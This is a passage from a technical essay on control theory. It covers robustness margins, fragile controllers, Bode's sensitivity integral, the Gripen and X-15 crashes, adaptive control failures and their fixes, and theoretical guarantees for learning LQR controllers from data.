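Structure in the error makes μ harder to calculate. For a few simple structures, including those with up to three separate blocks of error, the best rescaling gives μ exactly. *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, by Packard and Doyle, tabulates these cases. For other structures, the best rescaling gives only an upper bound on μ, so the proved margin can be smaller than the true one. Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, according to Lall (2001, *Summary and conclusions*), so no known method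 is fast for every large problem.

In practice, software computes a lower and an upper bound on μ, and the true margin lies between their reciprocals. Seiler demonstrates this on an unstable plant with an uncertain growth rate between 0.8 and 1.1 and an uncertain gain between 1.7 and 2.6, driven by an actuator with bounded error. The software scales all the ranges so that a margin of 1 corresponds to the whole set, and the loop is stable for every model in the set if and only if the margin exceeds 1. The software also returns a specific combination of errors that would destabilise the loop, so engineers can judge whether that combination could occur.

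The software can also produce a false guarantee. Older programs checked a grid of frequencies and could miss a narrow peak between two grid points. *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins*, a demonstration for MATLAB's robust control software, describes a weight on a spring whose damping is uncertain and could be zero. This system can become unstable only at exactly 1 radian per second, so almost any grid misses that frequency and the program overstates the margin. Since 2016, MATLAB has offered a way to calculate μ without a grid.

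### Controllers fragile to their own coefficients

A robust design protects only against the errors in its set, which usually excludes errors in the controller. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, gave examples in which vanishingly small changes to the coefficients of controllers designed by H-infinity, μ and other optimal methods would destabilise the system. A computer that rounds the coefficients introduces such changes, so a guarantee proved for the exact controller may not hold for the implemented one.

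In *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Mäkilä replied that the fragility problem was already well known, that it came from a poor choice of examples, and that changing the optimisation criteria would easily fix it. Moreira and Basilio later showed in *Fragility problem revisited* that the original article's measure of fragility can be very conservative.

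The critics seem largely right about H-infinity and μ as methods. Keel and Bhattacharyya noted that the fragile loops usually had extremely poor gain and phase margins. In a single loop, a relative error in the controller's response has the same effect as an equal error in the plant's, because L is the product of the two. The fragile controllers were therefore mostly fragile to plant errors as well, and a routine check of the margins would have exposed them. But their designers had used methods called "robust", and the examples show that such methods give no guarantee against errors that their criteria leave out.

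### Bode's integral

Some plants have poor margins under any controller. Hendrik Bode found the basic reason in the 1940s. If the loop gain falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does in physical loops, then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates),

where the integral runs over all positive frequencies and the sum also includes any unstable growth rates in the controller. If plant and controller are both stable, the right-hand side is zero. A controller that halves disturbances at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second must then amplify them elsewhere, for instance by doubling them between 10 and 20. An unstable plant makes the total positive, so the harm outweighs the benefit.

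In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first given in 1989, Stein (2003) compared the logarithm of sensitivity to dirt that a designer can move from one frequency to another but never remove. He argued that spreading the dirt in a very thin layer over an unlimited range of high frequencies, though possible in principle, would require precise control of the loop at frequencies where nobody knows how the hardware behaves. The dirt therefore has to fit within the plant's *available bandwidth*, which is always finite and is the range of frequencies in which the loop follows its design closely.

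Stein applied this to the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its pitch instability grew at 6 per second, roughly that of a one-foot stick balanced on a hand. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, writes out the resulting formula for the peak of |S|:

peak = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ],

where p is the growth rate, Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the designer wants good performance, and Ωₐ is the available bandwidth. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. The best phase margin Stein obtained from a realistic loop of this shape was 35 degrees, and the military specification required 45. Several design teams had argued for years about why they couldn't meet it. In the end the aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights without incident.

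Grauer, an engineer at NASA, re-examined the calculation with detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the bandwidth of 40 radians per second but found that it came mainly from how the actuators interact with the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the airframe's flexibility and the computer's sampling rate. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller as well as the hardware. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, estimating the bandwidth from the hardware overstated the achievable robustness. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The integral is exact, but forecasts based on it depend on the estimate of the available bandwidth, Ωₐ.

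Delay imposes a limit that can be calculated without such an estimate. Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, shows that if a plant's instability grows at rate p and the loop contains a delay τ, the peak of |T| is at least exp(pτ) for every controller. For a weight on top of a light stick one metre long, p is 3.1 per second. With a human reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the peak is at least 2.6, so by the small-gain theorem some relative error of 39% in the plant model would make the stick fall. For a 20-centimetre stick, an error of 12% is enough. The bound also applies to a learned policy, because it doesn't depend on how the controller was found. Doyle answers "No, not in general" to the question of whether anything can have guaranteed margins, because it depends on the plant.

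### The Gripen crashes

The linear proofs above also assume that actuators can deliver whatever the controller commands. Suppose a one-state plant follows dx/dt = ax + u, with a > 0, and the magnitude of the control u can't exceed U. If x becomes larger than U/a, it keeps growing even under full control. More generally, Stein points out that a loop containing an unstable plant is only locally stable, so a large enough disturbance or command will destabilize it. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have the same effect.

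The JAS 39 Gripen is a Swedish fighter that can't fly without automatic stabilisation. Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at its manufacturer Saab, wrote that the control system of such an aircraft typically has a phase margin of 45 degrees. When the combined commands from the pilot and the stabilising system require the control surfaces to move faster than they can, the surfaces lag behind, and this extra lag can use up most of that margin.

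A Saab Gripen prototype crashed on landing in February 1989. Saab redesigned the control laws, but in August 1993 the same pilot lost a second Gripen during a display over Stockholm. The official accident report, Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), attributes both crashes to defects in the control system. In the second, the pilot briefly moved the stick to its limit as he rolled out of a slow turn. The control surfaces reached their maximum speed, the aircraft responded late, and his corrections began to amplify an oscillation. Within about 2.5 seconds the aircraft pitched so far that it stalled, too low for him to recover, and he ejected unhurt. A warning about the surface speeds appeared only after the aircraft had become uncontrollable.

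Engineers already knew that the aircraft could stall with this version of the software. They considered the margin sufficient because they believed no pilot would fly in a way that caused a stall, and they left the hazard out of the pilots' manual. In effect, their set of models excluded some real pilots. Statens haverikommission called the engineers' judgement reasonable but thought existing data on such oscillations should have prompted a deeper analysis. Saab's tests had also shown that pilots moved the stick less in a simulator than in the air. For one pilot landing in similar turbulence, the measure of stick activity was 7 in the simulator and 24 in flight.

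Saab's next version of the software limited stick commands when the surfaces neared their maximum speed. FlightGlobal reports that this removed the delay, and Stein reports that the redesign was successful.

### Recht's objection and the robust-control reply

Ben Recht's lectures at Berkeley revived the argument over what such mathematics is worth. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), he writes that real robustness comes from "engineering expertise rather than mathematical rigor", and that nothing replaces years of simulation and pilot programmes. Building robustness into the optimisation also adds computational and conceptual difficulties, and universities seldom teach it. But a few weeks later, in *Structured Uncertainties*, Recht advised designers of mission-critical linear feedback systems to learn all the details of μ, so he does not reject the theory.

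In robust control, engineers can describe uncertainty and put bounds on it. Seiler's procedure separates what is known about a plant from what is not, gives each unknown a range and computes a margin for the whole set of possible models. Related methods cover systems that change over time and some nonlinear effects, including saturated actuators. For a two-jointed robot arm following a set path, his team took 102 seconds to compute a bound on the final position error. The bound covers every disturbance and joint error up to a stated size, but only for a linear approximation of the arm's motion. It became worse when the controller had to estimate joint speeds instead of measuring them.

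The Gripen case partly supports both sides. Limits on control-surface speed are a kind of error that engineers can describe, and Saab had already analysed them thoroughly for landings but not for the rest of the flight envelope. But the engineers could not have learned from a theorem how hard a pilot pulls the stick during a display, and they hadn't learned it from testing either. Saab relied mainly on ground simulators to validate the software, and the pilot had flown about 50 displays in Gripens. By the rule of three, even 50 clean displays would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. The aircraft that crashed was also lighter than the prototypes and had a stick that moved more easily. The accident board recommended both a deeper analysis of the control system and more flights that resembled operational use.

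Recht is right that choosing the set takes engineering judgement and testing. Robust control doesn't settle that choice, which is Lehtomaki's second question. But for a stated set, an exact margin covers combinations of errors that testers might never try. Results such as Bode's can also show, before anyone builds a controller, that a specification is probably unachievable, as a rough calculation could have shown the X-29 teams.

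The two approaches can work together for learned policies. Seiler and Venkataraman trained a policy by reinforcement learning on Doyle's example and confirmed that it could have very small margins. When they added random errors to the plant's input gain during training, the policy regained robustness. They had no theorem about how large a margin this training produces, which Seiler listed as an open problem.

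## Adaptive control, stability proofs and unmodelled dynamics

A robust controller is fixed, so it has to be conservative enough for every model in its set. An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains from the errors it measures while running, and can in principle suit whichever plant it controls. Engineers began building them in the 1950s, mainly for aircraft whose range of speeds and altitudes was too wide for one set of gains. By 1980 theorists had proved that several adaptive designs would stabilise a plant with unknown coefficients. In 1982 four researchers at MIT showed that these proofs relied on information about the plant that nobody has for a physical system.

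### Learning gains from the tracking error

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the usual method of adaptive control to the MIT rule, proposed in 1958. The designer chooses a *reference model*, which describes how the plant should respond to commands. The controller changes each gain in the direction that reduces the square of the error e = y − yₘ, where y is the plant's output and yₘ is the model's. This is gradient descent, which pattern recognition researchers adopted around the same time. The MIT rule could make a loop unstable if the error responded too slowly to a change in the gains, so theorists looked for rules with stability proofs.

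A first-order plant shows how such a proof works. Suppose the plant follows dy/dt = −y + 2u and the reference model follows dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is u = kᵣr + kᵧy. A designer who knew the plant would choose kᵣ = 1.5 and kᵧ = −1, which make it behave exactly like the model. The adaptive controller starts from a guess and updates it:

dkᵣ/dt = −re and dkᵧ/dt = −ye.

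Let a = kᵣ − 1.5 and b = kᵧ + 1 be the errors in the two gains. The tracking error then obeys de/dt = −3e + 2(ar + by). Now consider the quantity V = e² + 2a² + 2b². When we differentiate it, the terms containing the unknown a and b cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −6e².

V therefore never increases, so the tracking error and the gains stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the tracking error must eventually approach zero. Control theorists call such a V a *Lyapunov function*. The proof doesn't show that the gains reach 1.5 and −1, and they may not.

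### The stability theorems of 1978 to 1980

Between 1978 and 1980 Narendra and Valavani, Feuer and Morse, Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines, and others proved similar results for higher-order linear plants, with controllers that use only the plant's input and output. The theorems are global, so from any initial gains and for any bounded command, every signal stays bounded and the tracking error tends to zero.

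The designer doesn't need to know the plant's coefficients, but Annaswamy and Fradkov list several other requirements. The plant must be minimum-phase, and the designer must know an upper bound on its order, the sign of its response to fast inputs, and its *relative degree*. A plant whose gain falls as 1/ωⁿ at high frequencies has relative degree n. The basic theorems also assume no disturbances.

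The proofs require the error to respond to a change in the gains with a phase shift of at most 90 degrees at every frequency, so that the update rule pushes the error the right way on average. Knowing the relative degree lets the designer meet this condition. But, as with the LQR margins, a real plant's gain falls more steeply at high frequencies than the model's. Even a very weak response at a very high frequency violates the condition if its phase shift exceeds 90 degrees.

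### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Charles Rohrs examined these algorithms in his doctoral thesis at MIT. He also wrote papers on them with Lena Valavani, who had helped to prove one of the 1978 theorems, and Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, who had worked on LQG. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms it considered. Its numerical example is best taken from a later version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), which corrects errors in the first simulations.

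The plant in the example has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The first factor is the first-order plant described above, and the controller and reference model are unchanged. The second factor is the unmodelled dynamics, a fast, well-damped lag. At 1 radian per second it changes the gain by less than 1% and adds 7.5 degrees of phase lag. With fixed gains, the loop is stable for any kᵧ between −17.0 and 0.5. An engineer who fixed kᵧ at its ideal value of −1 would therefore have a gain margin of 17, far more than the usual rules of thumb require.

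Rohrs and colleagues started the adaptive controller with gains kᵣ = 1.14 and kᵧ = −0.65, which give a stable loop. With the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, the gains and the output's oscillation grew steadily until the system became violently unstable. The system remained stable with the command 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t.

The difference comes from the phase. At 16.1 radians per second the controlled plant lags by 180 degrees, so its output swings opposite to the command. Raising kᵣ enlarges that swing and increases the error, which makes the update rule raise kᵣ again. The rule accumulates the product of the error and the command. When both are sine waves of the same frequency, their product is a constant plus a ripple, and the constant accumulates without limit. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the controller has infinite gain, so in principle even a weak response from the plant can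 complete an unstable loop.

We can also calculate the gains that would make the plant reproduce the reference model's response to each sine wave. At 8 radians per second they are kᵣ = 1.28 and kᵧ = −5.1, well inside the stable range. At 16.1 radians per second they are 0 and −17.0, exactly at the edge of instability, and at higher frequencies they make the loop unstable. In this range of frequencies, adjusting the gains to reduce the tracking error moves them towards values that make the loop unstable.

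A designer can avoid such commands, but not disturbances. In another simulation Rohrs and colleagues set the command to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 to the output. The reference model's output is then zero, so the error equals the measured output, and the update rule becomes

dkᵧ/dt = −(measured output)².

The right-hand side is never positive, so kᵧ can only fall. The output seems to settle at a small constant error while kᵧ drifts towards −17.0, where the loop fails. The drift takes about 13 minutes if it is slow enough for the output to keep up. This time varies inversely with the square of the disturbance, so with a disturbance of 0.3 the loop would take about 22 hours to fail, and someone who tested it for a working day would see nothing wrong.

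This failure depends on both violated assumptions. The disturbance makes kᵧ drift, and the unmodelled lag makes some of the values it reaches unstable. Without the lag, the plant would be first-order and stable for any negative kᵧ. Rohrs and colleagues found the same effect with sinusoidal disturbances at every frequency they tried, and none of the algorithms they analysed could stop the drift.

### Anderson's reply and the meaning of "bounded"

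Brian Anderson, another control theorist, disputed the general conclusion. His *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He replied that the conditions it violated were sufficient but not necessary for stability, and that adaptive controllers did work in practice. The simulation at 8 radians per second supports his first point, because the system stayed stable even though the controlled plant lagged by 133 degrees, well beyond the 90 degrees that the proof allows.

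When a plant violates a stability theorem's conditions, the theorem no longer supports a claim of safety, and the remaining evidence is the controller's record in use. A short record can easily miss a failure such as slow drift. A later theorem strengthened the case against the original algorithms. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) reports that Georgiou and Smith proved in 1997 that a conventional adaptive controller has a robustness margin of zero, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to the plant can destabilise the system. This is a worse result than Doyle's for LQG control, which showed only that margins can be arbitrarily small.

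Anderson also criticised what the theorems promise when their assumptions hold. A proof that every signal is "bounded" permits a current of a million amps in a 10-watt motor, which would burn out long before the current got that high. This is a specification gap. In the first-order example, V gives an explicit limit on the tracking error, but it depends on how wrong the initial gains are. If both are wrong by 10, the proof allows an error of up to 20 even when the plant starts in perfect agreement with the model. Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, an earlier account of the same flight tests, likewise call boundedness and eventual convergence weak properties. They list the lack of a predictable response among the main obstacles to certifying adaptive flight controllers.

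### Bursting after quiet operation

Anderson's review also covers *bursting*, in which an adaptive system runs quietly for a long time, suddenly oscillates violently and then becomes quiet again. Bursting happens when the signals in the loop contain too little information to determine the gains.

In the first-order example with a constant command, every stabilising pair of gains that satisfies kᵣ = 0.5 − kᵧ eventually gives zero error. Two such pairs are kᵣ = 1.5 with kᵧ = −1, and kᵣ = 10.5 with kᵧ = −10. A little noise can move the gains a long way along this line without any visible loss of performance. With the unmodelled lag of Rohrs's plant, the loop becomes unstable once kᵧ falls below −17.0. The resulting oscillation provides enough information that the update rule can quickly find better gains. The loop then settles, and the gains can start to drift again.

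Dobrokhodov and colleagues saw a burst when they connected a conventional adaptive controller to the autopilot of a small unmanned aircraft in a ground simulation. They had used software to add a slow lag to the aircraft's response. The controller followed slowly varying turn-rate commands well for several minutes. When the command frequency rose to 1 radian per second, the controller commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second for about 20 seconds, then settled on new gains and tracked well again. In a separate simulation, it recovered from a jammed aileron in about 20 seconds but became unstable when the aileron started working again.

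Clean running time is therefore poor evidence for an adaptive controller, because the gains may be moving closer to instability throughout a perfect record.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened on 15 November 1967, a decade before the stability theorems were proved. The third X-15 rocket plane broke up over the California desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

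The system was Honeywell's MH-96, which the other two X-15s did not have. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 kept its gains as high as possible without causing instability. A filter isolated oscillations of around 0.5 hertz in the control signal. The gains rose while these oscillations were below a threshold and fell when they exceeded it. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, particularly during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

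During the climb, an electrical disturbance made the controls less effective. The X-Hunters' *America's Forgotten Astronaut* attributes the disturbance to an onboard experiment and reports that it also put false data on the pilot's instruments. The aircraft had drifted 15 degrees off its heading by its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, and it then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin upside down, diving at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented any further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under a vertical load of 15 g.

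According to NASA, the accident board concluded that Adams let the heading drift because he was distracted, misread his instruments and may have had vertigo. The electrical disturbance had added to his workload, and the adaptive controller then caused the break-up. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examined reconstructed flight data and put more weight on the electrical, control and instrument failures, and on design oversights in the pilot's interface. The board recommended that the control room have its own heading indicator, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

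The crash shows that an adaptive controller with a good record can make an emergency worse when the aircraft is far outside normal flight. That record was also short, since this was the aircraft's 65th flight, and 64 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of almost 5%. The crash is not evidence against the stability theorems, because nobody had proved one for the MH-96.

Dydek and colleagues simulated Adams's X-15 accident with a model of the MH-96 and then with a "provably correct" adaptive controller, which completed the manoeuvre safely. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. The simulation is too limited to support this. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller. With the MH-96, the simulated X-15 never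 came out of its spin, although Adams did recover from his. The new controller also used more measurements, was built on an LQR design and explicitly allowed for the actuators' limits. These improvements might have saved the simulated aircraft even without a stability proof.

### Dead zones, leakage, projection and excitation

In the 1980s theorists changed the update rules so that disturbances could not make the gains drift. With a *dead zone*, the controller stops adapting when the error is smaller than a threshold. If the threshold exceeds any error that disturbances can cause, the disturbances no longer produce drift. The designer must know how large the disturbances can be, and the controller doesn't correct errors below the threshold.

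*Leakage*, also called σ-modification, adds a term that pulls every gain back towards zero:

dkᵧ/dt = −ye − σkᵧ.

In Rohrs's example with the constant disturbance, a leak of σ = 0.075 would stop the drift at kᵧ ≈ −2.8, well short of −17.0. But even when the gains are correct, the leak pulls them away from those values. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the tracking error, so it vanishes when tracking is perfect.

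*Projection* keeps the gains inside a set that the designer chooses in advance. A lower limit of −10 on kᵧ would have prevented the slow drift in Rohrs's example from reaching the edge of instability. However, to choose such a limit the designer must know roughly which gains are safe for the real plant, including its unmodelled dynamics, and working that out is the main problem of robust control.

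A different approach keeps the original update rule but requires *persistent excitation*. Let φ(t) be the vector of signals that multiply the adjustable gains, here r and y. Excitation is persistent if there are positive numbers T and α such that

∫ φφᵀ dt ≥ αI over every interval of length T,

where I is the identity matrix. The signals must then vary enough, in every interval, to reveal an error in any combination of gains. If the other assumptions hold, the gains converge to their correct values, which rules out bursting and gives some tolerance of disturbances. The same need for informative data arises for modern controllers that learn a model of the plant.

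Rohrs's destabilizing command shows that excitation has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate. The command, a constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, is persistently exciting for two gains, but it excites the plant at a frequency where the first-order model is badly wrong. Excitation also disturbs the plant, and passengers on an aircraft would notice the disturbance.

With these modifications, theorists could prove that signals stay bounded despite limited disturbances and unmodelled dynamics, and that tracking errors are proportional to the size of those disturbances and dynamics. They could no longer guarantee zero error.

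### L1 control and its flight tests

*L1 adaptive control*, a method from the 2000s, is designed to guarantee how the system behaves while it is still adapting. The controller combines all uncertainty about the plant into a single signal and estimates that signal very quickly. A low-pass filter then removes the fast part of the estimate before it reaches the actuators, so the controller cancels only the slow part. This prevents fast adaptation from sending large, rapid commands to dynamics that the model leaves out.

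The theorem guarantees that the plant's input and output stay close to those of an ideal system from the start, and faster adaptation makes the match closer. It holds if a transfer function combining the filter, the reference model and the plant is stable, and if the uncertain forces do not change too steeply with the output. Because the transfer function includes the unknown plant, a designer can check its stability only for a stated set of plants. Xargay and colleagues add that the method has a time-delay margin that provably stays above zero.

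Dobrokhodov and colleagues flight-tested L1 control on Rohrs's problem, using the same unmanned aircraft as in their ground simulations. They again added the artificial lag and commanded a turn that oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, a frequency at which the response lagged the command by about 180 degrees.

| Controller | Result in flight with the added lag |
|---|---|
| Conventional adaptive | Gains drifted, and commands exceeded 100 degrees per second |
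| With e-modification | Stable, but failed to follow even the constant part of the command |
| L1 | Stable, and followed the constant part but not the oscillation |

The L1 controller was not supposed to follow the oscillation, whose frequency was well above its filter's limit of 0.6 radians per second. In another flight, the team let the conventional controller become unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds. The conventional controller's gains also slowly diverged in flight without added lag, so the problem is not confined to artificial examples.

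These results are good evidence that L1 control can cope with the failure Rohrs and colleagues found, but they come from one small aircraft, and the method's developers, Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao, took part in the tests. The team acknowledged that further tuning might have improved the rival controllers. The L1 controller briefly oscillated in turbulence because the team had set the limits on its estimate too tightly. The team reports that it checked the theorem's conditions for the nominal aircraft, so the flights with the added lag are empirical evidence of safety in a case the check did not cover.

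### What theorists can now prove

The strongest theorems still require the designer to describe the plant's structure in advance. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that good tracking doesn't require the gains to converge, so a controller can be safe before it has learned the right values, which is valuable if it must operate while it learns. But for a conventional design, the proof requires a known relative degree, a minimum-phase plant and a bound on the plant's order, or else a modified adaptation rule with limits on what the model omits.

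Proofs for neural networks are more limited. Adaptive controllers have used networks since the late 1980s to represent unknown nonlinear forces. In most of the proofs, the controller adjusts only the weights in the outer layer. The network's output is then linear in those weights, so the cancellation that worked for two gains works again. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that very few results exist for controllers that also adjust the hidden layers, because convergence is then very difficult to prove.

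## Learning a linear controller from data

Adaptive controllers learn while they run. Since about 2017, learning theorists have also studied a simpler arrangement, in which an engineer collects data from the plant, uses the data to compute a controller and then leaves the controller fixed. They usually test on LQR, because the Riccati equation gives the optimal controller when the plant is known. The *excess cost* of a learned controller, its cost on the true plant minus the optimal cost, therefore measures exactly how much worse it performs because the plant was unknown.

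In this work, the plant evolves in discrete time as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ, where w is Gaussian noise and the engineer doesn't know the matrices A and B.

### Learning a set of models

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a method called Coarse-ID control. The engineer runs N short experiments with random inputs, fits A and B by least squares, and bounds the errors in the two estimates by ε_A and ε_B. An optimisation then finds a robust controller that stabilises every plant within those bounds. The proof combines a statistical theorem, which shows that the errors shrink as 1/√N, with the small-gain theorem. It gives

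relative excess cost ≤ 5(ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)M,

where K* is the optimal gain and M is the largest factor by which the optimal loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. The bound applies only when (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)M is at most 1/5, and at that limit it allows a cost twice the optimum.

In classical robust control, the engineer has to judge which models belong in the set. Here the data determine the set, but only if the plant is linear and the sensors measure every state. The theorem therefore does not cover plants with unmodelled dynamics of the kind that destabilised Rohrs's adaptive controllers. It also covers only the finished controller, not what an unstable plant does during the experiments, and the analysis assumes that the engineer can reset the plant's state to zero before each experiment.

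In *Coarse-ID Control*, Recht illustrates the method with an invented data centre of three server racks. Without cooling, each rack's temperature deviation grows by 1% per step, and a little heat leaks between neighbours. The cost function penalises cooling 1,000 times as heavily as temperature. If noise in the data makes one rack's growth factor look smaller than 1, the fitted model implies that the rack will cool by itself. A controller designed for that model may save electricity by barely cooling the rack, which then overheats.

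Dean and colleagues simulated this plant. After 60 experiments of six steps each, a controller designed as if the fitted model were exact stabilised the true plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions, and the engineer would have had no warning of the failures. The robust method's optimisation has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, which warns the engineer. However, when the first controller did stabilise the plant, it often had a lower cost than the robust one.

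The proved bounds are far too loose to explain these results. With the theorem's error bound at 95% confidence, the cost guarantee applies to the three racks only after about 50 million experiments. In the simulations, Dean and colleagues instead estimated the errors with the bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data from the fitted model and refits it. These estimates were conservative, typically about twice the true errors, but they are statistical approximations rather than the theorem's bound.

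### Trusting the estimate

*Certainty equivalence* is the simpler approach of designing the optimal controller for the fitted model as if the model were exact. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proved that its excess cost is of order ε², where ε bounds the error in both matrices, while the robust method's bound is of order ε. Since ε shrinks as 1/√N, 100 times as much data reduces the certainty-equivalent bound by a factor of 100 and the robust bound by a factor of 10.

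The square arises because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. A small error in the model causes a proportional error in the gain, and a small error in the gain raises the cost only to second order. A single rack with a true growth factor of 1.01 shows both this effect and its limit:

| Estimated growth factor | Cost on the true rack |
|---|---|
| 1.005 | 1.7% above the optimum |
| 1.00 | 7.3% above the optimum |
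| 0.99 | 36% above the optimum |
| 0.96 | 18 times the optimum |
| 0.95 | Unstable |

Doubling the error from 0.005 to 0.01 roughly quadruples the excess cost. As the estimate approaches 0.95, the controller cools less and less until it can no longer stop the rack from heating up.

The theorem of Mania and colleagues therefore applies only when ε is small, and they stress that it must be much smaller than the robust method requires. For the single rack, the robust theorem applies if the growth factor is known to within 0.0065 and the effect of cooling is known exactly. The certainty-equivalence theorem needs an error below 0.0008, although the loop actually tolerates an underestimate of about 0.05. This gives engineers a reason to design robustly when their uncertainty is moderate and to use certainty equivalence when they have plenty of good data. Recht notes that certainty equivalence seems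 to work quite well in industrial practice.

Mania and colleagues also proved an ε² bound for LQG. This is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, which showed that no single margin holds for all LQG designs, because the tolerance in their result depends on the specific LQG problem, including the size of its gains and how quickly its errors die away.

The tolerance shrinks at least as fast as 1/Γ¹¹, where Γ is one plus the largest norm among several matrices, including the feedback gain. In the version of Doyle's plant discussed below, the feedback gain has a norm of 14, so with a cost weight of at least 1, the theorem requires estimates accurate to about 10⁻¹³. The theorem still holds for fragile designs, but no experiment could meet its accuracy requirement.

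### Convergence of policy gradient

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the controller's gain K directly, without estimating A and B. They try slightly different gains and move in the direction that lowers the cost. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on these methods, but until 2018 nobody had proved that they find the best controller even for LQR. This is hard to prove because two gains can each stabilise a plant while their average does not, so the cost C(K) is not convex.

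Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that the method nevertheless converges to the global optimum. The key step is an inequality called *gradient domination*:

C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the slope at K is almost zero, the cost must be almost optimal, so the search can't stop at a poor solution. This requires starting states that vary in every direction. The search must also avoid stepping across the edge of stability, where the cost becomes infinite, so the proof uses a step size that depends on the cost of the initial controller. With exact gradients, every step then lowers the cost, and every controller along the way stabilises the plant.

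Fazel and colleagues extended the proof to gradients estimated from simulated runs. The number of runs needed grows only polynomially with the problem's parameters. For a plant with d states, the method succeeds with probability greater than 1 − exp(−d), a bound of about 95% when d = 3.

The theorem assumes the search starts from a controller that already stabilises the plant. For an unstable aircraft, finding such a controller is a large part of the safety problem. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) addresses the case without this assumption. Fazel and colleagues also assume the controller has access to the full state. They leave out disturbances after the start, but expect the proof to extend to that case. Partial measurement is a more serious obstacle, and *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem* (2025) cites work on the lack of gradient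 domination when state information is incomplete.

Policy gradient can also need far more data than certainty equivalence. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares the two on a family of easy problems in which the best controller cancels the state. For plants with n states and d inputs, the excess cost of certainty equivalence after N runs is at most of order nd/N. The excess cost of a basic policy gradient method is at least of order T²n³d/N, where T is the length of a run. With 10 states and 20 steps, and ignoring constant factors, policy gradient needs 40,000 times as many runs to reach the same excess cost. The best variant analysed needs only d times as many runs as certainty equivalence, but the analysis gives it exact information about the plant that a real learner would have to estimate.

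Convergence to the optimal controller does not guarantee a stability margin, and Fazel and colleagues list robustness as an open problem. In continuous time, the optimal LQR controller tolerates any increase in gain, but in discrete time it may not. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives a discrete-time LQR problem in which the optimal loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than its model by a fraction 2√σ, where σ is the weight on control effort. With σ = 0.0001, an actuator 2% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilise the loop.

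### Policy search on Doyle's example

The optimum can be even more fragile when the controller has only partial measurements. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether reinforcement learning would reproduce the problem Doyle found in LQG. They sampled Doyle's plant ten times a second, set both the state weight and the process noise to 1,000, and used the negative of the LQG cost as the reward. The policy was a dynamic system with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, without a built-in model of the plant or an explicit Kalman filter.

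The search started from 30,000 random settings of the four numbers and took 100 gradient steps from each. Venkataraman and Seiler kept the best result:

| | Optimal LQG controller | Best policy found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Stable range of actuator gain | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.07 degrees | 0.33 degrees |

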